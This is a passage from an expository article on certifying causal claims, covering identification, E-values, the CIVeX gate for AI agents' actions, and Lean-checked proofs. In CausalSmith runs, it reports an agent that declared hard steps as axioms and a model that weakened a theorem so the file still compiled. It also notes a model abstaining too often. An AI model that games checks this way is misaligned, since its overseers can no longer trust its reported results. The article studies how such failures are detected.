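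| Instrument | Use a rota that sends patients to strict or lenient doctors | The rota is as good as random and affects recovery only through referrals | Whether lenient doctors refer more patients | Whether lenient doctors also give better care |
| Parallel trends | Compare with a clinic that never started referrals | Without referrals, recovery rates at both clinics would have changed equally | Whether the rates moved together beforehand | Whether they would have kept doing so |
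| Discontinuity | Refer only patients who score 60 or more on a pain questionnaire | Without referrals, recovery would change smoothly around a score of 60 | Whether suspiciously many patients score exactly 60 | Whether some unrecorded factor also jumps at 60 |

The makers of Stata, a statistics program, draw a randomised experiment as a graph with no arrow between the treatment and the other factors that affect the outcome. The experimenter made that arrow absent by randomising, whereas with the other licences somebody has to argue that an arrow is missing. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (Girshovitz, Zeltzer and Gilad-Bachrach, 2026) says the central conditions of the last three typically cannot be tested from the data alone.

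The licences can also support estimates for different groups of patients. The questionnaire cut-off gives the effect for patients who score around 60. The rota gives it for patients whose referral depends on which doctor they see, provided a strict doctor would never refer a patient whom a lenient one wouldn't. Two sound estimates can therefore differ, so the certificate has to name the patients it covers.

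### A derivation, or a proof that none exists

An analyst may not know in advance whether any formula will work for a given graph. In 2006, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl published the ID algorithm, which checks this. It takes an effect and a causal graph that marks where hidden common causes may exist, and either derives a formula for the effect or reports that the data can't determine it.

Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, gives a modern version. Applied to the clinic, with severity unrecorded but exercising recorded, it works like this:

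1. Keep the outcome and every variable that can affect it by a route that avoids the treatment. Here these are exercising and recovery.
2. Group the variables that hidden common causes connect. Exercising and recovery have no hidden cause in common, so each forms its own group.
3. For each group, try to remove every other variable from the problem, one at a time. A variable may go only if no hidden common causes connect it with anything downstream of it. Each removal divides the probabilities by a known quantity and cuts the arrows into that variable.
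4. If this works for every group, multiply the results and sum over the intermediate variables.

For the recovery group, referral can't go first, because recovery is downstream of it and severity affects both. Exercising can go. That cuts the arrow from referral to exercising, so recovery is no longer downstream of referral, and referral can go too. The result is the frontdoor formula:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(m | t) × [Σ P(y | m, t′) × P(t′)],

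where m is whether the patient exercises. The outer sum runs over m, and the inner one over both values of t′, referred and not referred.

Suppose 75 per cent of referred patients exercise daily, compared with 25 per cent of the others. Among referred patients, 55 per cent of those who exercise recover, as do 35 per cent of those who don't. Among the others, the rates are 85 and 65 per cent. These figures agree with the earlier table. Half the patients were referred, so the inner sum is 70 per cent for exercising and 50 per cent for not exercising. The recovery rate would be 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65 per cent if everybody were referred, and 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 50 = 55 per cent if nobody were. The effect is again +10 points, this time calculated without any record of severity.

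The assumptions are quite different, however. The frontdoor calculation works even if severity is unmeasured, but it assumes that severe pain doesn't affect whether people exercise, which seems doubtful. A lecture from the University of Edinburgh mentions the tobacco industry's old argument that a gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. Frontdoor adjustment could remove the confounding from such a gene if researchers measured everything through which smoking leads to cancer.

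Each removal in step 3 has its own assumption, in which the removed variable is the treatment, everything downstream of it is the outcome, and the remaining variables are the ones to adjust for. A program that saves these steps therefore already has the list of assumptions. It also never needs to try another order, because a removal only deletes arrows and can't block a later removal.

Now suppose the clinic recorded neither severity nor exercising. The algorithm can't remove referral and has nothing else to remove, so it stops. The variables it is stuck on form a structure called a *hedge*. *Enhancing Identification of Causal Effects by Pruning* (2018) explains that whenever there is a hedge, two causal models exist that give the same data but different effects. We have already seen such a pair for the clinic. In one model, severity is a hidden common cause and the effect is +10 points,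 while in the other, nothing hidden matters and the effect is −20 points. Both predict recovery rates of 50 and 70 per cent.

The procedure is complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever the graph allows one. In *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, Huang and Valtorta (2012) review a similar algorithm that they had already proved complete. If such an algorithm finds no formula, the graph allows none, which is a much stronger result than "no method found", provided the graph is right.

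A certificate should also cite the exact result it uses. The 2006 paper included a corollary for spotting failures from the shape of the graph, and Shpitser showed 17 years later that it is false. In the counterexample, the data determine the effect of setting two treatments together but not of setting one of them alone. A system that relied on the corollary would wrongly refuse to estimate the joint effect. The algorithm is unaffected, but *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) cites the corollary in a proof about effects within subgroups, so that proof needs to be rechecked.

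### What DoWhy prints

DoWhy, an open-source Python library for causal inference, already prints part of such a certificate. The user supplies a graph, and the library looks for a backdoor set, an instrument and a frontdoor variable. For each one it finds, it prints a formula and the assumptions that formula needs.

The DoWhy tutorial *Finding optimal adjustment sets* uses the effect of warm-up exercises on sports injuries as its example. The graph has 13 variables, four of which the researchers can't measure. With one setting, the library adjusts for fitness, team motivation and previous injury. It prints the assumption that any other variable affecting both warm-up and injury would not improve predictions of injury once we know the warm-up and those three. Other settings give adjustment sets of four and five variables, each with its own version of this assumption. Under "iv" (instrument)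 and "frontdoor", it prints "No such variable(s) found!"

For a frontdoor formula, the library prints three assumptions: the intermediate variable carries the whole effect, the first stage has no unrecorded common cause, and neither does the second.

The output leaves out some things a reader would want, including the graph and the settings. In the tutorial's last example, every variable has a cost, and the library is supposed to find the lowest-cost set. But the code gives the costs to one object and then calls an older one that has none. It prints a set that costs 5, although another valid set costs 3. The printed assumption is still the right one for that set, but the output doesn't show that the costs were ignored. A more important setting is "proceed_when_unidentifiable", which DoWhy's reference documentation lists as off by default. A certificate should record whether somebody turned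 it on.

### CIVeX's certificate, item by item

In *CIVeX*, Rovai (2026) attaches the certificate to a decision. CIVeX is a program that checks an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. In the worked example, an agent proposes giving a database table an index, which is a lookup structure that usually speeds up searches. Busy tables may be more likely to get an index, and how busy a table is also affects how much time an index saves, so a raw comparison could mislead.

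| Item | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Causal graph | Search volume and write volume affect both the choice to add an index and the time saved; no hidden common causes |
| Assumptions | The graph is correct; cases do not affect each other; tables with and without an index exist at every level of use; the estimate and its interval are statistically sound |
| Identification argument | Backdoor adjustment for search volume and write volume |
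| Estimate | 3.10 milliseconds saved |
| Lower confidence bound | 2.85 milliseconds (95 per cent, one-sided) |
| Provenance | A hash of the data |
| Risk limit | 0.05 |

CIVeX approves the action if the effect is identifiable, the lower bound is at least zero and the cost is acceptable. The example meets all three conditions. If the bound is below zero or the cost is too high, the verdict is "reject". If the effect isn't identifiable, the verdict is "experiment" for low-cost, reversible actions and "abstain" for all other actions.

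Rovai defines the last item in the table as an upper limit on potential harm, but the 0.05 in the example is only the cost of the action. A harmful index could slow the database by far more than that.

#### What the error bound covers

Rovai proves that the probability of CIVeX approving an action that is in fact harmful is at most 5 per cent. CIVeX approves an action only if the lower bound on its effect is at least zero, so it can approve a harmful action only when the true effect lies below that bound, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time.

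The bound limits harmful approvals as a share of all proposals, not as a share of approvals. If an agent proposed 1,000 actions, all harmful, CIVeX could approve about 50 of them and stay within the bound, even though every approved action would be harmful.

The bound also holds only if the graph is correct. At the back-pain clinic, if the graph left out severity, CIVeX would estimate an effect of −20 points and reject a useful treatment.

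#### What the tests show

CIVeX approved no harmful action in 1,890 simulated cases. In 840 of them, Rovai made a hidden common cause strong enough to reverse the sign of the raw association, and CIVeX still made the right decision 84.9 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, given the same graph and data summary and told to reason step by step, was right in 65.2 per cent of these harder cases. It also approved no harmful action but abstained too often.

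All the gain in this result came from the experiments, which the simulation supplied as perfect randomised trials. With certificates but no option to experiment, CIVeX did no better on the harder cases than a program that refuses everything.

Rovai also tested wrong graphs, but only mildly wrong ones. The test replaced recorded common causes in the graph with a mark for a hidden common cause. Because the mark indicated the problem, CIVeX correctly held back. The test didn't cover a more dangerous error, in which the graph leaves out a common cause and has no such mark.

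### What a useful refusal contains

"Not identifiable" is a correct answer, but it doesn't tell the clinic what to do next. *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) considers two ways to refine a graph, which are to measure the common causes behind a suspected hidden link or to measure what lies between a cause and its effect. The paper's algorithm finds every single refinement that would make the effect identifiable.

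With only referrals and recoveries on file, both kinds of refinement would work. A useful refusal could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How does a referral change the chance of recovery? |
| Verdict | Refused: an unrecorded factor may influence both |
| What the data allow | Any effect from −60 to +40 points |
| First way forward | Record the common causes, such as severity, then use backdoor adjustment |
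| Second way forward | Record what a referral makes patients do, such as exercises, then use frontdoor adjustment |
| Condition for either | No hidden cause may link the new variable with the others |

The range comes from the method in the earlier drug example, which puts recovery between 25 and 75 per cent if everybody got a referral and between 35 and 85 per cent if nobody did.

A single refinement helps only if it breaks every hedge in the graph. If referral also led patients to take painkillers, and separate hidden causes linked referral with exercising and with painkillers, no single measurement would be enough. Väänänen and colleagues checked more than 469 million unidentifiable cases in graphs of two to six variables. One refinement was enough in every case with two variables, in 80.7 per cent with four and in 55.2 per cent with six. With six variables, measuring an intermediate step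 was the only solution in 31.0 per cent of cases, and analysts who think only of confounders would miss it. Measuring common causes was the only solution in 9.1 per cent.

These percentages give every possible graph equal weight, so they don't show how often one measurement would solve the problem in a real study. The condition in the last row is also hard to meet, because severity has to cover *all* the common causes, and a pain score from a busy doctor may not.

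### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

When nobody can rule out a hidden common cause, the certificate can at least record how strong one would have to be to explain the result. The usual measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. It uses the risk ratio, the probability of the outcome with the treatment divided by the probability without the treatment.

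A hidden factor can distort a risk ratio only if it is linked to both treatment and outcome. Let a be the largest ratio by which some level of the factor is more common among treated people than among untreated people. Let b be the largest ratio by which the factor can change the outcome's probability within either group. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) sets out Ding and VanderWeele's result that the factor can inflate the risk ratio by at most

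ab / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the answer when both links are equally strong. Setting a = b = E and asking for a distortion as large as the observed ratio RR gives E² = RR × (2E − 1), and so

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A risk ratio of 2 gives 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden factor with both links weaker than 3.41 could not explain the whole association. Unequal links of 6 and 2.5 would also be enough to explain it, and *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) gives the equation for the full set of pairs.

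The *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends dividing the two adjusted risks when an effect is in percentage points. The clinic's ratio is 65/55, or 1.18, so the E-value is only 1.65. Severity is four times as common among referred patients, and its other link is 2.7 (80 against 30 per cent). A reader of the certificate should therefore know that a second factor much weaker than severity could account for the +10 points, although the E-value doesn't show whether such a factor exists.

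The certificate should also give the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect, as *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) explains. In *Interpretable Discovery of Heterogeneous Causal Dose-Response Curves* (2026), a study of air pollution and deaths in counties, the death rate was 1.089 times as high at 9 micrograms per cubic metre as at 5, which gives an E-value of 1.40. Across subgroups, the E-values for that end of the interval ranged from 1.18 to 1.41. The study reports these figures because the assumption that its recorded variables cover all the confounding can't be verified.

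Calculating an E-value is easy to automate but easy to get wrong. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) has language models compute and interpret E-values, but it prints the formula with |RR − 1| in place of RR − 1. For a treatment that halves a risk, this gives an E-value of 1, which would mean that no confounding is needed to explain the result. The correct method first inverts any risk ratio below 1, which again gives 3.41. The certificate should therefore include the risk ratio as well as the E-value, so a reader can repeat the calculation.

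### Wording no stronger than the evidence

A careful certificate is of little use if the report then overstates the result. ProCARE, a system that analyses routine health records, checks the wording of each factual claim before it enters the report. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProCARE*, require an evidence certificate that links the claim to a result file, the code that produced it, the relevant part of the study plan, the description of the data and any assumption or limitation. The claim must also pass a policy on wording:

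| Type of claim | What it needs | Wording that ProCARE blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A count, table or figure | Anything that extends the result beyond the patients studied |
| Association based on a stand-in measure | A valid stand-in and a stated limitation | "The treatment caused", "the treatment is safe" |
| Causal effect | Design assumptions, an adjustment plan and a suitable method | Causal language when the support is only descriptive |
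| Safety or cost | Detailed safety records, or billing data | Claims of cost-effectiveness without any costs |

Under these rules, the clinic could report that referred patients recovered less often, but not that referral makes recovery less likely. If a claim fails, the system removes it or rewrites it as a limitation.

Fan and colleagues tested ProCARE on 36 tasks with the records of 1,295 liver-cancer patients. Evidence was missing for 6 per cent of the claims in its reports. Switching off the certificates raised this to 26 per cent, mostly because of unsupported causal or comparative claims. The code ran successfully just as often without certificates, so testing the code alone would have missed the difference. The share of claims without evidence also fell with more detailed instructions, from 9 per cent when the user stated only a goal to 3 per cent when the user specified the method.

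The policy checks whether an adjustment plan exists, but not whether it is adequate. It could therefore accept the claim "referral lowers recovery" with a plan to adjust for age alone. Fan and colleagues state that a successful run does not establish adequate control of confounding.

### Assumptions that another agent has to challenge

ARA, the system by Girshovitz and colleagues, is meant to examine the plan itself. One AI agent proposes a study design and states its assumptions. A second agent challenges them and asks for further checks, such as a test on an outcome the treatment shouldn't affect. It can approve the design only after at least two rounds and only if it has no objections left.

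ARA then turns the assumptions into tests of the analysis code. It generates one artificial dataset in which the assumptions hold and up to three in which it violates one, for instance by letting people manipulate their scores around a cut-off. The code should recover the known effect in the first dataset and report the planted problem in the others. If the code fails, another agent repairs it, for up to 12 rounds.

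The team ran ARA on 33 published studies, each with a precise and a vague version of the question, and compared it with a single request to Claude Opus 4.6. ARA's estimates were closer to the published ones for precise questions but further away for vague ones. The single request once gave a confidence interval on the opposite side of zero from the published one, and ARA never did, but one case doesn't prove much. ARA failed to give an interval more often, for 11 of the 33 precise questions against 7, and for 13 of the vague ones against 5. An ARA run cost about $12, compared with 15 cents for the single request.

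Some intervals were missing because of crashes. In other cases, which were closer to refusals, ARA reported that the data lacked an instrument or a necessary variable, or it described an association instead of an effect. The benchmark counts both as failures. Recording *refused* separately from *failed* would let readers tell them apart, although experts would still need to check ARA's reasons because they come from a language model.

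The planted problems work best for conditions that leave traces in the data, such as scores bunched at a cut-off. An unrecorded common cause, such as severity if the clinic's file omits it, may leave no trace. To find it, the second agent would have to ask how the doctors decide whom to refer.

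## Can a machine check the theorem that a certificate cites?

Anyone who relies on a certificate that cites backdoor adjustment has to trust that the theorem is true and that the system applied it correctly. Published theorems are occasionally false, like the corollary about the ID algorithm that stood for 17 years. Programs can now do much of the checking, which is easiest when an answer comes with its own evidence.

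### Answers that come with a witness

Suppose a clinic wants to split four physiotherapists between a morning and an evening shift. Three pairs share childcare and can't work at the same time: Ana and Ben, Ben and Chloe, and Chloe and Dev. An ordinary program might just report that a rota exists. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses this kind of problem to introduce programs that also return a *witness*, evidence that the particular answer is right. Here the witness is the rota itself, with Ana and Chloe in the morning and Ben and Dev in the evening. Anyone can check it by confirming that no pair shares a shift.

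Suppose Ana and Chloe can't work together either. The answer becomes "impossible", and the witness is the loop Ana–Ben–Chloe–Ana. If Ana works mornings, Ben has to work evenings, so Chloe has to work mornings, which clashes with Ana. Any loop with an odd number of pairs leads to the same contradiction. A checker only has to confirm that the loop closes, has an odd number of pairs, and uses only pairs on the list. The user doesn't need to know the harder fact that every impossible case contains such a loop.

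Finding the loop takes little extra work. The program puts Ana on the morning shift, puts everyone who clashes with her on the evening shift, and so on, recording whose assignment led to each new one. If two people who clash end up on the same shift, the program traces both assignments back to find the loop.

Certifying algorithms became popular partly because of a bug in LEDA, a software library. Early versions of its test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines wrongly answered "no" for some networks. Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019), in *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, recount how the developers then rewrote every algorithm to return a witness for a checker to verify. The developers thought the checkers were too simple to contain mistakes, but researchers found a flaw in one when they tried to prove it correct. That checker was supposed to confirm that a set of pairs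 was the largest possible with no member in more than one pair, but it never checked that the pairs were in the input.

### Proofs too long to read

A witness for "impossible" can be much longer. Suppose we must colour each number from 1 to 5 red or blue so that no sum a + b = c has all its numbers in one colour. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red (2 + 2 = 4) and 3 must be blue (1 + 3 = 4). That leaves no colour for 5, since 1 + 4 rules out red and 2 + 3 rules out blue.

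With five colours, a valid colouring exists for the numbers up to 160 but not up to 161. Heule (2017) proved this in *Schur Number Five* with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. If no such values exist, the solver can write a *proof log*. Each line adds a condition to the formula, and a checker confirms that adding it cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. The last line is a contradiction, so the original formula had no solution.

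Heule's proof log takes up more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. Solving the problem took about 14 years of processor time. Converting the log and checking it with a program that had been proved correct took another 36.

Proof logs are now routine, and the SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires every solver in the main track to produce one. *A Resolution-Based Interactive Proof System for UNSAT* (Czerner, Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest logs at recent competitions are approaching a terabyte.

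Heule's formal check left out one step, the dozen or so lines of code that translate the colouring problem into logic. A small error there could make the solver work on a different problem. Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues (2026), in *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions*, studied a variant in which a and b must be different numbers. They found a five-colouring of the numbers up to 207, which anyone can confirm by checking 10,609 pairs. If Heule's code had accidentally required a and b to differ, the solver would have solved this variant instead, with every logical step correct.

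### Lean and the Causalean library

Theorems about causal effects cover infinitely many graphs and distributions, so they need a richer language than the one solvers use. Lean is a proof assistant, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs in complete detail. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem among the results that now have formal proofs in Lean or similar systems.

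Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Causal Smith*, describe Causalean, a Lean library for causal inference with 8,179 checked declarations. Of these, 5,375 are theorems and most of the rest are definitions. People chose what to include and how to state it, AI agents drafted the code, and a person reviewed the resulting statements. The library covers causal graphs, identification, estimation, experiments and the learning of graphs from data, including many of the licences in earlier sections:

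| Licence | Theorem in Causalean |
|---|---|
| Backdoor adjustment | `backdoor_identifiable_ae` |
| Frontdoor adjustment | `frontdoor_identifiable_ae` |
| Instrument | `late_wald` |
| Parallel trends | `att_did` |
| Discontinuity | `rdd_identification` |
| Linear effects with non-Gaussian noise | `lingam_identifiability_kurtosis` |

A certificate's licence field could contain one of these names and the version of the library. The field would be empty for a method without a theorem, such as Uehara's PEIT.

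The theorem's name has to come with its exact conditions. The last theorem in the table requires noise with non-zero kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are compared with a Gaussian's. Some non-Gaussian distributions have zero kurtosis, so knowing that the noise is non-Gaussian isn't enough to apply this version. Similarly, the library's main results include a proof that the ID algorithm's formulas are correct for discrete variables, but not the proof needed to justify a refusal, which is that the algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists.

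### Files that compile without proving the claim

Lean can accept a file that proves much less than it seems to. Tan and Syrgkanis describe three ways this can happen:

| What the file contains | Example | How a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| A placeholder | The word `sorry` where the proof should be | Lean prints a warning and lists `sorryAx` among the axioms |
| An added axiom | A difficult step declared true without a proof | Lean lists the axiom by name |
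| A vacuous definition | A definition of "identifiable" that is true of every effect | Only by reading the definition |

The Lean command `#print axioms` lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three standard axioms are harmless. Roughly, they state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an item from any non-empty collection, and that items declared equivalent become equal once grouped. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. Lean's *Axioms* shows why with a two-line file that declares a false statement as an axiom and uses it to prove that 2 = 5.

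Causalean has no placeholders and no handwritten axioms. Some of its proofs about finite graphs, and a few calculations, use `native_decide`, a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the result as correct. The shortcut also appears in the list of axioms, because those proofs depend on Lean's compiler as well as its much smaller kernel.

The vacuous definition is the most dangerous of the three because the list of axioms looks normal. If "identifiable" is defined so that it is true of everything, Lean will correctly accept a proof that the effect of physiotherapy is identifiable from data that don't record who received it or how they recovered.

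The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. An independently written checker also accepted the file, because the version in use had a different bug. The developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean, including one that Claude wrote and proved consistent under human supervision. A certificate should therefore name the checkers used and their versions.

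### Does the formal statement match the claim?

More checkers can't help if the statement is wrong. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrates this with the Goldbach conjecture, which is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis wrote a version in Lean that used subtraction of natural numbers to compare the sum with the target. In Lean, this subtraction stops at zero, so 6 − 20 equals 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfied the altered conjecture for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, which added no axioms.

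A formal proof may also differ from the written argument that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. A formal proof of the right statement still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't verify every step of the written argument.

These distinctions matter more now that AI systems produce proofs in bulk. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. That supports formal checking, but Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on this collection.

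### CausalSmith's audit, statement by statement

CausalSmith, the research system that Tan and Syrgkanis built around Causalean, includes an audit of this kind. Its AI agents propose a theorem about causal inference, work out an informal proof, translate everything into Lean, complete the formal proof and write a paper.

The system stores each result as a network of about a hundred statements, linked to show which depend on which. Each statement has an English version, a Lean version and a status of *unreviewed*, *matched* or *drift*. If a statement changes, every statement that depends on it goes back to *unreviewed*.

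A simple scan first checks the proof and every library file it uses, rejecting any file with placeholders or added axioms. Several agents then check that each Lean statement has assumptions and conclusions equivalent to those of its English version. Another check looks for assumptions the proof never uses, since these may mean the formal statement is weaker than intended. Finally, two different language models review the whole network again without referring to the earlier reviews.

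Tan and Syrgkanis saw the need for this in their own runs. In one, an agent declared the difficult steps as axioms instead of proving them, and the file still compiled. In another, a model changed an assumption, so the code proved a weaker theorem than the one in the paper. For example, a paper might present an adjustment theorem for any set of variables while the Lean version covers only a single yes/no variable.

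Of CausalSmith's 144 recorded runs, 14 produced an accepted result. Another 59 were mathematically sound but not novel enough, and 71 failed because reviewers rejected the proposal or the mathematics. All 14 successes came from the 44 runs that tried to fill a gap in existing work, such as a missing bound. The other 100 runs, which tried to relax an assumption, compare methods or study a new setting, produced none. Only one success came from the 94 runs on identification and causal models, so CausalSmith has so far added few new licences.

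Its strongest result concerns backdoor adjustment for a common cause with many possible values, such as a patient's postcode. With n patients and d postcodes, the smallest mean squared error that any method can guarantee is of the order

1/n + (d / (n log n))²,

provided d is at most of the order n log n and both treatments are reasonably common in every postcode. Earlier work had proved that no method could do better than this, but the best known estimators fell short by a factor of log² n. CausalSmith found an estimator that closes the gap by treating common and rare postcodes differently. Lean checked the new half of the argument. The older half enters as an explicit condition of the theorem, so readers can see that it comes from another paper.

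The weak point is the comparison between English and Lean. Tan and Syrgkanis write at one point that the audit "guarantees" a match, but they also acknowledge that language models carry it out and that they haven't estimated its error rate. Models also wrote both versions. The reported outcomes of the 144 runs don't show how often the audit caught or missed a mismatch. Readers can check individual statements against the code on the project's website, and they had confirmed 12 of 22 for the postcode result.

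### Sorting the hypotheses of backdoor adjustment

Even with a perfectly matched statement, Lean only shows that the conclusion follows *if* the hypotheses hold. Take the back-pain clinic's certificate for +10 points, which adjusts for severity. Its graph has three arrows: severity → referral, severity → recovery and referral → recovery. The theorem's hypotheses fall into three groups:

| Hypothesis | What can settle it | At the clinic |
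|---|---|---|
| The graph has no loops | A program | In the order severity, referral, recovery, every arrow points forward |
| Nothing in the adjustment set is downstream of the treatment | A program | Only recovery is downstream of referral |
| The adjustment set blocks every backdoor path | A program | Severity blocks the only one |
| Both treatments occur at every level of severity | A test can probe it | Count the patients in each group |
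| The data show the independences that the graph implies | A test can probe it | This graph implies none |
| The graph is right and leaves out no common cause | It stays an assumption | Doctors assessed severity first and considered nothing else related to recovery |
| "Referral" means the same treatment for everybody | It stays an assumption | All the physiotherapists offer a similar programme |
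| One patient's referral does not affect another's recovery | It stays an assumption | Referrals don't create long waiting lists |

#### What a program can check

The first three hypotheses are about the graph as drawn, so a program can settle them without any data. Causalean treats path blocking as a reachability problem. The program searches for a path to the outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. The search must stop at any variable in the adjustment set, unless two arrows on the path meet there. It can continue through such a meeting point, called a collider, only if the collider or a variable downstream of it is in the adjustment set.

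This check is most useful for larger graphs, where it may seem safe to adjust for everything on file. Suppose the clinic also knows who keeps a pain diary. Anxious patients are more likely to keep one and to get a referral. Fit patients are more likely to keep one and to recover. The clinic records neither anxiety nor fitness. Adjusting for severity alone is correct. Adjusting for severity *and* the diary opens the path

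referral ← anxiety → diary ← fitness → recovery,

because anxiety and fitness become associated among people who keep a diary. The program can return this path as a witness that the adjustment set is wrong, much like the loop in the rota problem.

#### What a test can probe

The clinic can check the fourth hypothesis by counting, because it has many patients with and without a referral at both levels of severity. If it also adjusted for postcode, some postcodes might contain only a few patients, all of them referred. The clinic couldn't tell from the count alone whether doctors there always refer people or whether this was chance.

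Tests of the graph depend on its missing arrows. The larger graph has no arrow between severity and diary-keeping and implies that they are unrelated, so an association between them would count against it. The original graph joins every pair of variables, so it implies no independences and no data from the clinic could contradict it. If its certificate reported "no conflict between graph and data", that would be true but would give no evidence that the graph is correct.

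#### What remains an assumption

Without a graph, as in the dental example, the theorem rests mainly on the untestable hypothesis that, among equally severe cases, who gets a referral is unrelated to how well they would do anyway. Drawing a graph splits this hypothesis in two: a program can check whether severity blocks the paths, but a person has to vouch that the graph is right. Whether the graph is right is no easier to establish than the original hypothesis, but it is easier to discuss with a doctor.

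A Lean file can state assumptions as axioms or as hypotheses in the theorem itself ("if the graph is right, then…"). The axiom list doesn't show hypotheses. For instance, CausalSmith's postcode result has a clean axiom list, although it depends on a bound that Lean didn't check.

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes a design for checking the calculations around a language model that keeps assumptions visible. A certificate is valid only if Lean accepts the proof and the list of axioms the proof depends on includes nothing except the three standard axioms and a set of declared, named assumptions. One of these assumptions is that a data sample consists of independent draws from the same distribution.

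That makes an audit simple, but a false axiom can undermine every proof that uses it, as the 2 = 5 example shows. A theorem with a false hypothesis is still true but doesn't apply. It therefore seems safer to state the assumptions behind causal claims as hypotheses, provided the system copies them into the certificate's assumptions field.

Lean could accept both of the clinic's earlier certificates, the one for −20 points and the one for +10, because each conclusion follows from its own graph. The check rules out mistakes in deriving the conclusion from the premises, so nobody has to argue about the theorem or the algebra. The clinic still has to ask its doctors whether they took severity into account.

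## Which conclusions fall when one assumption fails?

If the clinic's doctors say they also considered something the clinic never recorded, one assumption has failed, and the clinic has to find every conclusion that depended on it. A person can do this for a single estimate, but when a system has drawn thousands of conclusions, many from earlier ones, a program has to do it. Computer scientists worked on this problem in the 1970s and 1980s under the name *truth maintenance*.

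### From justifications to sets of assumptions

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) summarises Jon Doyle's influential 1979 design for a program that stores each belief with its justifications. Each justification lists the beliefs that the program must currently accept, and those it must not, for the justification to be valid. For example, the program might store the belief that a museum is open because it is Tuesday and nothing suggests a public holiday. If the program is told that the day is a holiday, it looks for another valid justification. If there is none, it withdraws the belief and then rechecks everything that relied on it.

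De Kleer objected that this program can hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which makes it hard to compare two views or return to an earlier one. His own program stores each conclusion with the minimal sets of assumptions sufficient to derive it. A set is minimal if the conclusion would no longer follow from it after removing any one assumption. A conclusion stands as long as we accept every assumption in at least one of its sets.

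When a new conclusion follows from several premises, the program works out its sets like this:

1. Take one set from each premise and merge them. Do this for every combination.
2. Add the sets from any other way of reaching the same conclusion.
3. Drop any set that contains a smaller one on the list, since the smaller one is enough.
4. Drop any set that contains a known contradiction, meaning assumptions that can't all be true. De Kleer calls these *nogoods*.
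5. If the conclusion's sets have changed, update everything derived from it.

In de Kleer's example, the premises are x + y = 1 and x = 1, and the conclusion is y = 0. The example has five assumptions, A to E, and the program has already recorded that A, B and E can't all be true.

| Set behind x + y = 1 | Set behind x = 1 | Merged set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, C | A, B, C | Kept |
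| A, B | D, E | A, B, D, E | Dropped: contains A, B and E |
| B, C, D | A, C | A, B, C, D | Dropped: contains A, B and C |
| B, C, D | D, E | B, C, D, E | Kept |

If A fails, y = 0 still stands on the other set. If B fails, it falls, because both sets contain B.

Database researchers use nearly the same calculation, called *why-provenance*, to explain why a row appears in the answer to a query. Peter Buneman, Sanjeev Khanna and Wang-Chiew Tan introduced the name in 2001. Say a shop lists all customers who live in a city where it has a branch. Maya is on the list because of her address and either of two local branches, so her entry has two minimal sets of rows, one with her address and the first branch and one with her address and the second. She stays on the list if one branch closes, but not if her address is deleted. As in de Kleer's program, combining tables merges sets, and alternative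 matches add sets. The main difference is that why-provenance has no step for contradictions.

#### What the sets cost

The number of minimal sets can grow very quickly. If a conclusion rests on a chain of 20 claims and each claim has two unrelated licences, any choice of one licence per claim supports the conclusion, so there are 2²⁰ minimal sets, or more than a million. Provan (1988) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems* that generating all the sets takes exponential time in the number of assumptions for almost all inputs. De Kleer thought such cases rarely arise by accident and considered the method practical with 1,000 assumptions.

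An auditor often doesn't need all the sets. To see what happens if one assumption fails, a program can remove it and derive the claims again from the saved justifications. For simple if-then justifications, this takes time proportional to the size of the record. The program can also recompute only the results that the change affects. Wong, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Eureka* that their agent system avoided 65 per cent of repeated computation this way over 12,000 test updates.

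### The pavement graph with a second licence

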